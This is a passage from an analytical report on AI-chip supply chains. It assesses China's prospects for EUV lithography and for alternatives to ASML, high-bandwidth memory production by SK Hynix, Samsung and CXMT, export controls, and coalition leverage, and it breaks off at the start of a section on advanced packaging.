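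The Shenzhen prototype could plausibly produce a few working chips around 2030. Commercial production by 2033 would require China to do in eight years what took ASML 12 to 14, with less experienced suppliers and fabs. That isn't impossible, particularly if AI improves quickly, but the late 2030s remain the better estimate. The Korean specialists interviewed in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) also doubt that China can build a viable machine within a decade. They think some announcements of progress are meant to attract funding or persuade Washington that its export controls are pointless.

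### How many machines China would need

One machine would not change much, but China would not need as many as ASML has sold. A rough calculation gives the scale. Suppose that a Chinese EUV machine printed 80 wafers an hour and ran 60 percent of the time, and that each wafer needed 14 EUV exposures, about right for a 5 nm process. Each machine could then support

80 × 0.6 × 730 / 14 ≈ 2,500 wafers a month.

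Nvidia's H100 is a die of about 8 cm² made on a process of that class. About 63 fit on a wafer, and at a yield of 45 percent, 28 of them work. At that yield, twelve EUV machines would be enough for about 10 million chips like the H100 a year, which would make China a large exporter. At a yield of 9 percent, the same output would take about 60 machines. The fabs would still need immersion machines for the other layers, as well as enough memory.

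China could have a useful fleet of a dozen EUV machines as little as two or three years after its first good one, given that Aishengna hopes to build 20 immersion machines in its second year of production. The AI Futures Project's milestone of large-scale commercial use probably already implies such a fleet.

China would need far more machines to catch up with the rest of the world. ASML delivered 44 EUV machines in 2025 and expected to deliver about 65 in 2026 and more than 80 in 2027, on top of the hundreds already in use. Khaleej Times' *ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand* (2026) reported plans for 110 a year by 2028, with perhaps a dozen more. Patel estimates that each gigawatt of new AI data centres takes about 3.5 EUV machines, according to *Dylan Patel* (2026), a summary of his March interview. At that ratio, 110 machines making only AI chips could support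 31 gigawatts a year, and a dozen about three.

IO+'s *The limits of innovation* (2026) reported that ASML is working on a new machine platform for the early 2030s. A Chinese machine that matched ASML's current models in 2038 would therefore be at least a generation behind, and the Netherlands could still keep the most advanced chips from China. But ASML expects its supply to fall short of demand in 2027 and 2028, and if such shortages persist, the countries served last may be glad to buy Chinese chips that are a generation or two old.

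## Other lithography and other hardware that could avoid ASML

The forecasts for Chinese EUV assume that China will build the kind of machine ASML built. CSIS warns against relying on that assumption and thinks China is just as likely to look for a way around ASML as to copy it. In the 1980s, many engineers thought optical lithography was near its limit at 1,000 nm, and IBM and Bell Labs invested heavily in X-rays, but conventional light sources kept improving for decades.

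China or anyone else could print fine patterns without ASML's machines, or build AI hardware that doesn't need such fine patterns. Either approach would matter only if it supplied chips in bulk. A useful threshold is 10 million H100-equivalents a year, the output that would make China a large exporter.

The alternatives to ASML's lithography replace different parts of it:

| Route | What it would replace | Main developers | Stage in 2026 |
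|---|---|---|---|
| Nanoimprint | The whole scanner | Canon (Japan), Prinano (China) | On sale; memory makers are testing it |
| Electron-beam writing | The scanner and the mask | Several research groups and small firms | Routine for making masks, too slow for wafers |
| Directed self-assembly | Some patterning passes | Chipmakers and research institutes | Research |
| X-ray lithography | The whole scanner | Substrate (United States) | Prototype |
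| Free-electron laser | The light source only | xLight (United States) | Funded prototype |
| Steady-state microbunching | The light source only | Tsinghua University (China) | Physics experiments |

### Nanoimprint

Nanoimprint lithography stamps the pattern into the resist. Canon launched its machine in October 2023, and Koch and Patel (2025), in *Nanoimprint Lithography*, describe how it prints:

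1. An inkjet printer puts drops of liquid resist on one field of the wafer, an area of 26 by 33 mm.
2. The machine lowers a transparent template with the pattern in relief. The centre touches first and pushes excess resist outwards.
3. Microscopes look through the template at marks on the wafer, and the machine shifts or bends the template until the two line up.
4. A flash of ultraviolet light hardens the resist. The machine lifts the template and moves to the next field.

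This takes about 1.3 seconds, plus a tenth for other tasks. With about 100 fields on a wafer, one station prints

3,600 / (1.3 × 1.1 × 100) ≈ 25 wafers an hour.

Canon sells the stations in sets of four, and each set prints 100 wafers an hour, compared with 220 for an ASML EUV machine. Speed is not the obstacle, because a set probably costs a tenth as much as an EUV machine and a chipmaker could buy more of them. Ten sets running 60 percent of the time and printing 14 fine layers per wafer could support about 31,000 wafers a month, roughly what a dozen slower Chinese EUV machines might manage.

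Resolution isn't the main obstacle either. Canon claims its nanoimprint tool can print lines 14 nm wide, enough for a 5 nm-class process (Shilov 2023, *Canon Prepares Nanoimprint Lithography Tool To Challenge EUV Scanners*). *Metrology Requirements for Nanoimprint Lithography* (Resnick 2026), a presentation from Canon's nanoimprint subsidiary, shows a 19 nm pattern.

Defects are a much bigger problem. Resnick reports up to 0.03 defects per square centimetre over five months of tests and considers that good enough to mass-produce flash memory, which has spare cells to replace faulty ones. A large processor tolerates far fewer. If every defect were fatal, 14 imprinted layers at that rate would leave

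exp(−0.03 × 8 × 14) ≈ 3 percent

of 8 cm² dies working, before any other losses. Saving half of them would take a defect rate about five times lower. Designers can switch off some faulty cores, but not enough to close that gap.

Templates also wear out. Customers told Koch and Patel that a template lasts about 50 wafers, or two hours of printing. Canon claims more than ten times that, and Resnick's figure of 80 lots would be about 2,000 wafers at the usual 25 per lot. An ordinary mask lasts for well over 100,000 wafers. Copying templates is fairly quick, but inspecting one takes about as long as it lasts in use, and any missed flaw appears in every field the template prints.

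Reports on nanoimprint alignment seem to conflict. Canon promises 4 nm or better, and Resnick shows averages of 2.2 to 2.4 nm, apparently from 2021. The most demanding layers of DRAM need 2.1 to 2.8 nm, according to *Nanoimprint performance improvements for high volume semiconductor device manufacturing* (Shudo, Torii and colleagues, 2024). SPIE's *Nanoimprint lithography coming into its own* reported that a speaker from Micron's memory business said nanoimprint can already meet the general requirement at the tightest pitch. Koch and Patel say the error is about four times too large, which makes sense if they mean advanced processors, where the target is closer to 1 nm.

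The companies working on nanoimprint don't seem to expect a breakthrough in processors. Dai Nippon Printing, a Japanese template maker, plans mass production in 2027 but is targeting sales of only 4 billion yen (roughly $25 million) in fiscal 2030, according to The Cannata Report. Canon has returned to optical lithography with its first new dry 193 nm scanner in 24 years, though only for older kinds of chip (*Canon возвращается в большую игру* (2026)). By the mid-2030s, nanoimprint could plausibly help Japanese or American companies make memory, but probably not AI processors.

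If Canon solved these problems, restricting access to the finest printing would require Japan's cooperation as well as the Netherlands'. Japan's current rules would not be enough because, according to Koch and Patel, they do not prohibit re-export, so a foreign buyer could pass a Canon machine on to China. A Chinese fab without EUV might accept defects that TSMC would not. The Chinese company Prinano has a similar machine and has used it to make optical chips on small wafers, but it has disclosed no yields, defect rates or customers, according to MForum.ru's *Китайская Prianano показала потенциал применения наноимпринтной технологии в фотонике* (2026).

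### Electron beams and self-assembly

An electron beam can draw lines finer than EUV prints, without a mask, but it draws them piece by piece. Writing one modern mask takes at least eight hours, according to Koch and Patel. A mask pattern covers about 137 cm² and a wafer about 707 cm², so at the same speed a single layer on a single wafer would take

8 × 707 / 137 ≈ 41 hours.

An EUV machine prints about 9,000 wafers in that time. The Dutch company Mapper tried to speed up electron-beam lithography with thousands of parallel beams, but it went bankrupt in 2018 and ASML bought its patents. In 2025, Zhejiang University announced an electron-beam machine that reportedly draws 8 nm lines and is useful for research and prototypes. No state is likely to make AI chips in volume with electron beams by the mid-2030s.

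Directed self-assembly gets fine patterns from chemistry. Engineers coat the wafer with long molecules, each made of two plastics that repel each other but are joined end to end. When heated, the molecules line up in stripes. The spacing of the stripes follows

spacing ∝ N^(2/3) × χ^(1/6),

where N is the length of the molecule and χ measures how strongly the two plastics repel each other. Halving the spacing takes molecules about 2.8 times shorter. But the stripes form only if χ × N is above about 10.5, so very short molecules just mix. The most common pair of plastics reaches a spacing of roughly 22 nm, finer than one round of pitch halving on an immersion machine.

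Self-assembly still needs a scanner to print the guide lines that keep the stripes straight, and then to cut the stripes into circuits. The stripes also form defects, as crystals do. The method might save a Chinese fab some patterning passes, but the fab would still need its immersion machines.

### X-rays

X-rays have shorter wavelengths than EUV light, so they can in principle print finer lines in one exposure. Substrate, a start-up in San Francisco, generates X-rays with a particle accelerator small enough to fit in a fab. It claims to have printed contact holes 12 nm wide and connections 30 nm apart from centre to centre, according to Bits&Chips' *US startup Substrate raises $100M to take on ASML and TSMC*. It also claims that one exposure will be enough for every layer at 2 nm and beyond.

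Outsiders have confirmed little of this. Particle.news' *Substrate Touts X-Ray Lithography Breakthrough After $100 Million Raise* reports that Reuters could not independently verify the company's images. According to SemiAnalysis' *How to Kill 2 Monopolies with 1 Tool*, Substrate has at least partly overcome the main difficulties: almost nothing bends or reflects X-rays, and a bright, steady source usually requires a huge accelerator. TechInsights' *Substrate X-Ray Lithography* compares the method to one that IBM demonstrated in the early 1990s. IBM's method had good resolution but did not reach volume production, and Substrate's headline claims are also about resolution rather than speed or defects.

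Substrate also needs new resists, masks and optics, and has to keep the X-rays from damaging transistors. 莊, in *挑戰台積電與ASML！美國新創Substrate押注X射線微影、技術成本僅High-NA EUV十分之一*, reports that experts expect this to take at least five more years. Howells (2026), in *Could X-ray lithography disrupt the economics of advanced chip manufacturing?*, allows a decade or more between a laboratory demonstration and volume production. ASML took 13 years to get from demonstration machines to commercial use, which favours the longer estimate. On that estimate, there is little chance of a large supply before 2035.

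Substrate plans to run its own fabs in the United States instead of selling machines, so its success would not equip fabs elsewhere. It would weaken the Dutch position, though, because the Netherlands could no longer stop every leading-edge fab by withholding EUV machines. The United States could still cut off ASML by withholding its American light source, so the smallest possible coalition could be the United States alone.

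### Accelerators as light sources

xLight, another American start-up, wants to replace only the light source in ASML's machines. Its free-electron laser sends electrons at nearly the speed of light past a row of alternating magnets, which make them wiggle and give off light. The wavelength is

λ = (d / 2γ²) × (1 + K² / 2),

where d is the distance over which the magnets repeat, γ is the electron's energy divided by its energy at rest, and K measures the strength of the magnets. With d at 2 cm and K at 1, EUV light takes electrons of about 540 million electronvolts. The light also pushes the electrons into bunches much shorter than its wavelength. N electrons in such a bunch radiate in step, so their power grows with N² instead of N.

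The electrons need a large accelerator, and xLight's installation would cover about 100 by 50 metres next to the fab (Jacobs, *Ex-Intel CEO Pat Gelsinger is back in chipmaking with an xLight deal*). In June 2026 the U.S. Department of Commerce awarded the company $150 million for a prototype (*Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS Incentives with xLight*, 2026). xLight was also raising $350 million from investors (Dina, *xLight EUV bet*, 2026).

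xLight's design could produce about 5,000 watts in theory and feed up to 20 scanners, according to 陳, in *英特爾前執行長坐鎮！美AI新創公司想分食艾司摩爾獨佔已久的光刻機蛋糕*. Those two figures don't go together very well. Split among 20 scanners, 5,000 watts is 250 watts each, less than half of what ASML's 600-watt sources provide, and the mirrors that distribute the light would absorb some of it. At 600 watts each, one accelerator could serve eight scanners at most. A breakdown would then stop all eight.

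ASML is also improving its own light source, which has reached 1,000 watts in a laboratory. Jacobs's *ASML pushes EUV power to 1,000 watts* reports that the company expects the higher power to raise output from 220 wafers an hour to more than 330 by 2030. xLight plans to test its prototype with an ASML machine in Albany, New York, in 2028, but JPMorgan says ASML sees no reason to adopt a free-electron laser. Tom's Hardware, in *ASML snubs Elon Musk-backed particle accelerator chipmaking tech*, expects such lasers to need a decade or more to rival plasma sources in fabs. Even if xLight's source succeeds, it would only add a second American supplier at a step the United States can already block, and the scanners would still come from ASML.

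Tsinghua University's version matters more for the coalition because it is Chinese. In steady-state microbunching, a laser keeps electrons in very short bunches as they circulate in a ring, so they could give off strong EUV light on every lap. Tsinghua and German researchers reported in *Nature* in 2021 that they had demonstrated the mechanism in Berlin. But their bunches lasted only one lap and were spaced 1,064 nm apart, about 80 times the EUV wavelength. According to the AI Futures Project, the university has reportedly received funding for a test site in Xiongan, near Beijing.

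A working ring would solve only the light-source problem, and the Shenzhen prototype's main weakness is its optics. Microbunching is therefore unlikely to bring Chinese EUV production forward from the late 2030s, though it could later make Chinese machines more powerful.

### Older chips with memory stacked on top

Finer patterns mainly let a chip do more arithmetic with the same area and power, but memory speed often limits how fast it runs a model. According to Nvidia's specifications, an H100 can do 989 trillion 16-bit operations and read 3.35 trillion bytes from memory each second, or about 295 operations for every byte.

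When a language model writes text, the chip reads each of the model's two-byte weights and uses it for one multiplication and one addition per request, so handling *b* requests together takes *b* operations per byte. Below about 295 simultaneous requests, memory speed limits the H100. An older chip with a third of the arithmetic speed but equally fast memory would match the H100's speed up to about 98 requests. This estimate leaves out the data the chip stores about each conversation, which usually makes memory matter even more.

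Stacking memory directly on the processor lets data move between them faster, because the connections are short and many more of them fit. Wei Shaojun of Tsinghua University, a senior figure in China's chip industry association, claimed in late 2025 that 14 nm processors with 18 nm memory bonded on top could rival Nvidia's 4 nm chips. His claim was about a design rather than a measured result on a large model. It is believable for running models but much less so for training, which handles a lot of data at once and is often limited by arithmetic speed. Stacking also makes the processor harder to cool.

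This route suits China well. Some Chinese executives hope that domestic immersion machines will support stable 14 nm production by about 2030. If they do, 14 nm chips with stacked memory could be the first useful AI hardware that China makes without any ASML machines. These chips could handle a meaningful share of inference in China by the early 2030s if Chinese companies master the bonding and make enough memory.

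### Analog and photonic chips

Analog in-memory chips avoid moving the weights at all. Each weight is the electrical conductance G of a tiny memory cell. A voltage V across the cell produces a current G × V, and the currents from all the cells on a wire add up:

I = Σ G × V.

One step thus does many multiplications and additions, on cells that do not need the finest lithography. IBM researchers reported a 14 nm chip of this kind in *Nature* in 2023. Five of the chips ran a speech-recognition model with 45 million weights almost as accurately as conventional hardware, and the chip reached up to 12.4 trillion operations per second per watt. But a language model the size of GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, would need nearly 20,000 of these chips. The cells' conductances also drift over time, and training would have to change them very precisely.

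Photonic chips do similar calculations with light, in channels hundreds of nanometres wide that older fabs can make. The American company Lightmatter reported in *Nature* in 2025 that its photonic processor had run image-recognition, language and game-playing models at close to normal accuracy. It did 65.5 trillion operations a second on about 80 watts, or about 0.8 trillion per watt. This is roughly the same as Nvidia's A100 from 2020 and less than the H100's 1.4 trillion. Converting signals between light and electronics uses much of the energy. Tsinghua researchers claim 160 trillion operations a second per watt for their Taichi chip, but they tested it on much smaller tasks than running a large language model.

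Neither technology seems close enough to supply a large share of AI computing before the mid-2030s. If one did, it could come from the United States or China, and a Chinese success would be hard to stop by withholding lithography.

### Large clusters of weaker chips

The simplest way to make up for weaker chips is to use more of them. Nvidia's older chips give a rough idea of how many more. The table below lists three chips, each with a die of about 8 cm², and the number of each needed to match a training cluster of 100,000 H100s.

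| Chip | Process | 16-bit operations per second | Power per chip | Chips needed | Power for the chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 5 nm class | 989 trillion | 700 W | 100,000 | 70 MW |
| A100 | 7 nm | 312 trillion | 400 W | 317,000 | 127 MW |
| V100 | 12 nm | 125 trillion | 300 W | 791,000 | 237 MW |

The V100 dates from 2017, and a new design on the same process would do better. But even the V100 cluster's extra electricity is affordable. The cluster draws 167 megawatts more than the H100s, which adds about $88 million a year at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, while 100,000 H100s cost billions of dollars.

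Connecting the chips is harder because processors that train one model must constantly exchange results. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910C chips with optical cables. Its theoretical peak is about 300 quadrillion operations a second, compared with 180 quadrillion for Nvidia's 72-processor GB200 system, but it draws roughly four times the power.

Real training runs suggest a further loss of speed. Huawei reported in 2025 that it had trained a 718-billion-weight model on about 6,000 Ascend chips at 30 percent of their theoretical speed. Meta reported 38 to 43 percent when it trained Llama 3 on up to 16,000 H100s. Both companies measured their own systems, and they trained different models. If the V100 cluster ran at 30 percent of its theoretical speed instead of 40, it would need about 1.05 million chips and 316 megawatts.

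China could also spread a training run over several sites, which CSIS reports it is already doing. CSIS thinks doing this for very large runs would require new training methods that let distant sites work without waiting for each other.

Clusters of weaker chips are the only route here that already supplies AI computing in volume, and the most likely to supply a meaningful share before the mid-2030s. They let China avoid EUV, but China will still depend on ASML until Chinese immersion machines can replace the imported ones.

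Making 10 million H100-equivalents a year, rather than enough for one cluster, would take about 94,000 wafers a month with chips like the A100 and 235,000 with chips like the V100, at a yield of 45 percent, compared with 30,000 for the H100 itself. The V100s made in a year would draw 24 gigawatts, a large but manageable load for China, which has been adding hundreds of gigawatts of generating capacity a year. Memory would be a tighter limit. A V100 carries four stacks of HBM and an H100 five, so a year's output would need more than 300 million stacks with V100s, compared with 50 million with H100s. The V100's stacks are older and smaller, but China is already short of HBM for the chips it makes.

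## High-bandwidth memory and South Korea's share

For now, a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits China's output of AI chips more than a shortage of wafers does. Two of the three firms that sell HBM in volume are South Korean, so South Korea could matter as much to a coalition as the Netherlands does, as long as Chinese memory makers stay behind.

### Why processors need HBM

A chip running a language model often waits for data, because it has to reread all the model's weights for each word or part of a word. A model with 30 billion two-byte weights has 60 gigabytes to read. An Nvidia H100 reads that in about 18 milliseconds. Reading it from a single module of DDR5, the ordinary memory in servers, would take almost a second.

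The speed of a memory depends on how many data connections it has and how fast each one runs:

bytes per second = connections × bits per second on each / 8.

A fast DDR5 module has 64 connections that each carry 8 billion bits a second, for a total of 64 gigabytes a second. A stack of HBM3E, the generation that still brought in most HBM revenue in mid-2026, has 1,024 connections that each carry up to 9.6 billion bits a second, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*. That is a total of about 1,230 gigabytes a second, 19 times as much. That many connections are practical only over very short distances, so the stack has to sit right beside the processor.

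### How it is made, and why tall stacks fail more often

HBM starts as ordinary DRAM, but with larger dies:

1. The fab etches thousands of narrow holes into each die and fills them with metal. These are through-silicon vias (TSVs), the vertical connections.
2. It grinds down the back of the wafer until the vias show, leaving silicon thinner than a hair.
3. It cuts out the dies and stacks 8 or 12 of them on a base die, which handles the traffic to and from the processor. Heat holds each new layer loosely in place.
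4. It heats the finished stack to complete all the joints, then fills the gaps with liquid epoxy containing silica.

The last two steps are SK Hynix's method. CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, has chosen the same method, according to ZDNet Korea's *中 D램 업체, HBM3 개발 난항…韓 추격 아직 '시기 상조'*.

One bad layer can ruin a whole stack. If each layer goes on successfully with probability *p*, a stack of *n* layers works with probability

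pⁿ.

Twelve bonding steps at 99 percent each give 0.99¹² ≈ 89 percent. Small differences in *p* matter a great deal:

| Success per layer | 8 layers | 12 layers | 16 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 92% | 89% | 85% |
| 95% | 66% | 54% | 44% |
| 85% | 27% | 14% | 7% |

CXMT reportedly gets yields of 25 to 30 percent on 8-layer HBM3, the generation before HBM3E, with faults in both the vias and the stacking (DonanımHaber's *Çin'in HBM rakibi çuvalladı*). If every loss came from adding layers, about 85 percent of layers would succeed. Matching the 70 percent yield that Reuters' sources give for SK Hynix would take about 96 percent. CXMT would have to eliminate about two-thirds of its per-layer failures, which is hard but not a different order of difficulty.

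### Shares by firm and by generation

South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung took 83 percent of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, and Micron took the rest, according to Counterpoint Research. SK Hynix owes its lead to HBM3E. Samsung has done better with HBM4, which doubles the number of connections to 2,048. Samsung began shipping HBM4 in volume in February, while problems with the memory's data signals delayed SK Hynix's volume shipments until the third quarter.

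The investment bank Bernstein estimates that Samsung overtook SK Hynix in HBM revenue in the third quarter (권 2026, *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*). It put Samsung's revenue at $8.7 billion, up 33 percent from the previous quarter, and SK Hynix's at $7.6 billion, up 11 percent. Bernstein based these estimates on exports from the Korean provinces where each company produces. Its figures imply that the two firms were almost level in the second quarter, whereas Counterpoint had SK Hynix 50 percent larger. Applying Bernstein's growth rates to Counterpoint's shares would leave SK Hynix ahead, so it is uncertain whether Samsung overtook it.

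SK Hynix expects HBM4 to pass HBM3E in its shipments and revenue in the fourth quarter. UBS forecasts that Samsung will have 41 percent of the HBM market in 2027 and SK Hynix 39 percent, measured by storage capacity. Counterpoint also expects Samsung to lead that year, according to ITHome's *Counterpoint：三季度全球 DRAM 营收逼近 2000 亿美元，同比大增 369% 实现超级周期* (2026). South Korea's position would not change much, since the two companies would still have a combined 80 percent under UBS's forecast.

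The buyers are mostly American. KB Securities, a Korean broker, estimates that Nvidia, Google and AMD will account for 88 percent of demand in 2027, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung, SK hynix face AI memory doubts despite record profits*. SK Hynix sends about 65 percent of its HBM to Nvidia, according to an estimate in The Korea Times' *Nvidia's weakening AI chip dominance to benefit Samsung* (2026). The Korean firms would have few other customers if their relations with the US government broke down.

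### Where the factories are

The United States has a fifth of the HBM market by ownership but almost none by place of production. Its share belongs to Micron, which has made its HBM dies in Japan and Taiwan and done most of the stacking in Taiwan. Samsung and SK Hynix make their HBM in South Korea.

Several new plants would change this slowly:

| Firm | Site | Work | Target date as of early 2026 |
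|---|---|---|---|
| Micron | Boise, Idaho | DRAM wafers | First wafers in mid-2027 |
| Micron | Singapore | HBM packaging | 2027 |
| Micron | Hiroshima, Japan | DRAM for HBM | About 2028 |
| SK Hynix | West Lafayette, Indiana | HBM stacking and packaging | Second half of 2028 |
| Micron | Clay, New York | DRAM wafers | About 2030 |

The Indiana plant will stack DRAM dies but not make them, so it will still depend on SK Hynix's Korean fabs. Micron has said it will also bring HBM packaging to the United States, after its second Idaho fab, which it hoped to have running by the end of 2028. Until it does, Micron would have to send wafers from Idaho to Asia for stacking.

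South Korea is expanding sooner. SK Hynix's M15X fab in Cheongju should reach full capacity by the end of 2026, according to *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청* (권 and 박, 2026), and the company is speeding up construction of more fab shells in Yongin and Cheongju. It will fit them out in stages so it can slow down if demand weakens.

South Korea and the United States can cut off the supply of high-bandwidth memory on their own because American export rules bind Micron wherever it produces. If the United States left export decisions to the governments hosting Micron's factories, the coalition would also need Japan and Taiwan, and Singapore once Micron's plant there opens.

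### The American controls

In December 2024 the US Commerce Department restricted exports of HBM to China. Its rule uses a measure called memory bandwidth density,

bandwidth / area of the memory package,

and requires a licence above 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. An early HBM2 stack with 256 gigabytes a second on about 92 mm² scores 2.8, and every later generation scores much higher. The rule therefore catches essentially all HBM in production, though an exception lets some slower stacks through under conditions. HBM that a manufacturer has already joined to a processor falls under the rules for AI chips instead.

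The rule also applies to Samsung and SK Hynix because their fabs use American technology, so the United States did not need South Korea's consent to stop South Korean HBM from reaching China. South Korea can still influence enforcement, and it has reason to be cautious because both companies run some of their biggest plants in China, though those plants don't make HBM.

A second set of rules limits the American equipment that Chinese fabs making advanced DRAM can import. In January 2025 the Commerce Department widened its definition of advanced DRAM to include any die with more than 3,000 TSVs, which is roughly the number in each die of an HBM stack. These rules came late for CXMT. The 2024 Tom's Hardware article *China's CXMT begins mass-producing HBM2 memory well ahead of schedule* reported that the company had already ordered HBM tools from American and Japanese suppliers, and that Applied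 Materials and Lam Research had received licences to supply it.

Smuggling weakens the controls on the memory itself, which is why CNAS recommends tightening them. But Chinese buyers pay several times the normal price for HBM from unofficial channels, according to Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, so the controls evidently still limit supply. Huawei, Cambricon and two other Chinese designers raised their AI chip prices by 20 to 50 percent in 2026 as memory costs rose.

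### Is CXMT one generation behind?

CXMT had sent HBM3E samples to several Chinese chip designers by late October 2026. Reuters' sources said CXMT would begin limited production within two months, with yields of 20 to 30 percent. Alibaba's chip division and Cambricon are among those testing the memory and could use it in products in 2027.

In May 2026, Futurum's *Escape Velocity* put China one generation behind in HBM and said HBM4 was due in 2027. Its claim that CXMT was already shipping the equivalent of HBM3E was premature. In April, ZDNet Korea had reported that CXMT was ordering only enough materials to make samples of the older HBM3, and an industry source doubted that even HBM3 would reach volume production that year.

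CXMT's record by generation looks like this:

| Generation | Peak speed per stack | Leaders' volume production began | CXMT |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2 | 0.4 TB/s | 2016 | Reported volume production in 2024 |
| HBM3 | 0.8 TB/s | 2022 | Samples by October 2025 |
| HBM3E | 1.2 TB/s | 2024 | Limited production due by end of 2026 |
| HBM4 | 2 TB/s | 2026 | None |

The 2024 report on HBM2 was probably wrong or concerned very small quantities, because Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) found that no Chinese manufacturer could yet make HBM in volume. Targets for HBM3 have also slipped. In October 2025, UDN's *長鑫高頻寬記憶體 2026年量產* forecast that CXMT would reach full production of HBM3 in 2026 and would not finish developing HBM3E until 2027.

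CXMT's newest product, HBM3E, is one generation behind in name but closer to two in performance, since one of Reuters' sources said it tested nearer to SK Hynix's HBM3. The gap is at least three years, because SK Hynix and Samsung began commercial production of HBM3E in 2024 and CXMT will reach volume production in 2027 at the earliest. People familiar with the company put the lag at three to five years, according to Asianet Newsable's *China's CXMT starts HBM3E production amid US semiconductor curbs*. If that lag holds, CXMT will make HBM4 in volume between 2029 and 2031, later than Futurum's forecast of 2028.

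### How many AI chips CXMT could equip

Nobody outside CXMT knows how much HBM it will make, but a rough calculation gives the number of AI chips each wafer could equip. It assumes that a wafer holds 500 HBM dies, enough for 62 stacks of eight. If a quarter of the stacks work, the wafer yields about 16 usable stacks. Futurum counts eight stacks in each Huawei Ascend 910C, so one wafer would equip two chips. At SK Hynix's reported yield of 70 percent, it would equip five or six.

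| DRAM wafers a month | AI chips a year at 25% yield | AI chips a year at 70% yield |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 70,000 | 200,000 |
| 30,000 | 700,000 | 2 million |
| 100,000 | 2.3 million | 6.6 million |

The first row matches a line that the Wuhan foundry XMC has been building since early 2024 but has not confirmed is working. The second may match CXMT's packaging plant in Shanghai, due by the end of 2026. Tom's Hardware gives the plant's capacity as "about 30,000 units a month" without defining a unit. Wafers seem more likely than finished stacks, because 360,000 stacks a year at, say, $500 each would bring in only $180 million, a poor return on a plant costing at least $2.5 billion. If the units are stacks, the plant could equip only 45,000 Ascends a year.

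Even so, CXMT can supply memory for very few AI chips by the end of 2026. Epoch AI forecast 240,000 Ascend chips with Chinese HBM that year. Making that much HBM would have taken about 10,000 wafers a month at CXMT's yields, far more than samples and limited production require. Huawei may have another source. In March it launched a card with 112 gigabytes of HBM that it designed itself, and it has not said who makes the memory.

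The number of stacks per chip could also fall. Futurum labels the 910C's memory HBM3, but its figure of 3.2 terabytes a second works out to 0.4 for each of the chip's eight stacks, which is the speed of HBM2. If CXMT's new stacks run at HBM3 speed, four of them would match the 910C's total bandwidth, though with less total capacity, and each memory wafer would then equip twice as many chips.

China would become a large exporter of AI chips at around 10 million H100-equivalents a year, or 12.7 million Ascend 910Cs. At eight stacks per chip, the high-bandwidth memory would take about 540,000 wafers a month at 25 percent yield, or about 190,000 at 70 percent. Morgan Stanley expects CXMT's entire capacity to reach 500,000 wafers a month by 2028, according to The Korea Times' *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?* (2026). Most of those wafers will go into ordinary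 DRAM, so CXMT needs better yields more than it needs new fabs.

### What the shortage does

SK Hynix says it has effectively sold all the DRAM and HBM it will make through 2029, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* (2026). Customers are asking for more than twice what it can supply. Some now want shorter stacks, because the dies for two 12-layer stacks make three 8-layer ones. The company expects demand to exceed supply through 2030, and Counterpoint doesn't expect the main new fabs to start production before 2028.

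While the shortage lasts, the Korean firms lose almost nothing by refusing to sell high-bandwidth memory to Chinese buyers, since other customers will take every stack. The shortage also gives them bargaining power with buyers of ordinary memory. Korean media reported that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance were seeking long-term contracts for server memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, some through 2035.

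The shortage also funds a competitor, CXMT, which earned 132 billion yuan ($19.6 billion) in the first nine months of 2026, after a loss a year earlier, and raised another 66.6 billion yuan by selling shares in July. But nearly all of its earnings came from ordinary DRAM, which makes switching to HBM look unattractive. According to CNAS, a gigabyte of HBM takes three to four times as many wafers as a gigabyte of standard DRAM. If that ratio assumes yields like SK Hynix's, it would be 8 to 11 times at CXMT's yields. The average DRAM price in the third quarter was $1.90 per gigabit, or about $15 per gigabyte, according to Counterpoint. At CXMT's yields, a 24-gigabyte HBM stack would therefore have to sell for roughly $3,100 to $4,100, before the cost of stacking, to earn as much per wafer as ordinary DRAM.

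Few buyers with access to SK Hynix would pay that, but Chinese designers cut off from it might, and the state could make up the difference. The export controls therefore create the customers that CXMT needs for its HBM. HBM prices fell over the year to mid-2026 while ordinary DRAM prices soared, but ICT Business' *AI Demand Reshapes DRAM Rankings in 2Q26* (2026) reported that analysts expect HBM prices to rise sharply in 2027, which would strengthen CXMT's incentive to make HBM.

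The shortage may also end sooner than SK Hynix says. Samsung's and SK Hynix's shares had fallen to about half their peaks by late November, partly because investors feared oversupply, and both firms say contract volumes can change with demand. A glut would cut CXMT's profits and give the Korean firms a reason to want Chinese customers back. Seoul might then press Washington to relax the rules.

### Whether HBM will outlast lithography

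HBM will probably fail as a chokepoint before lithography does. CXMT already makes DRAM in large volumes but still has to learn to drill and stack dies. It doesn't need EUV for this, since Micron built its HBM3E from dies printed without it. CXMT says its latest process reaches a half-pitch of just under 12 nm with quadruple patterning on immersion machines. If China lags the leaders by three to five years, it would have HBM3E in volume between 2027 and 2029, roughly a decade before the AI Futures Project expects Chinese EUV machines at commercial scale.

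Laila Khawaja, research director at Gavekal Technologies, calls the remaining gap in Chinese memory "hard to close", and the leaders will have moved on to HBM5 or beyond by the time CXMT masters HBM4. But that lead does little for a coalition that wants to deny China useful AI chips, because HBM3E is fast enough for powerful ones. CXMT's reliance on imported immersion lithography machines to print its dies offers a better chance of preserving the chokepoint. If the MATCH Act stopped ASML from servicing those machines, CXMT's yields could fall along with SMIC's. HBM would then last longer as a chokepoint, but only because of the limits on lithography, and the decision would lie with the states that control the machines.

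South Korea's importance depends on whether the coalition wants to deny HBM to China or supply its own members. Denial requires both South Korea and the United States, and Washington has shown that it can set the rules for both. The coalition cannot supply its members without South Korea, because Micron would have to increase its HBM output more than fivefold to match the entire mid-2026 market, and the planned American plants will not come close to that before 2030.

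## Advanced packaging

TSMC dominates advanced packaging, the step that joins a processor to its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so Taiwan comes close to controlling it. But packaging is easier to learn than lithography, so Taiwan's position may not last as long as the Netherlands' position in lithography.

### How CoWoS works

TSMC's method, CoWoS, is short for "chip on wafer on substrate", which is roughly the order of assembly:

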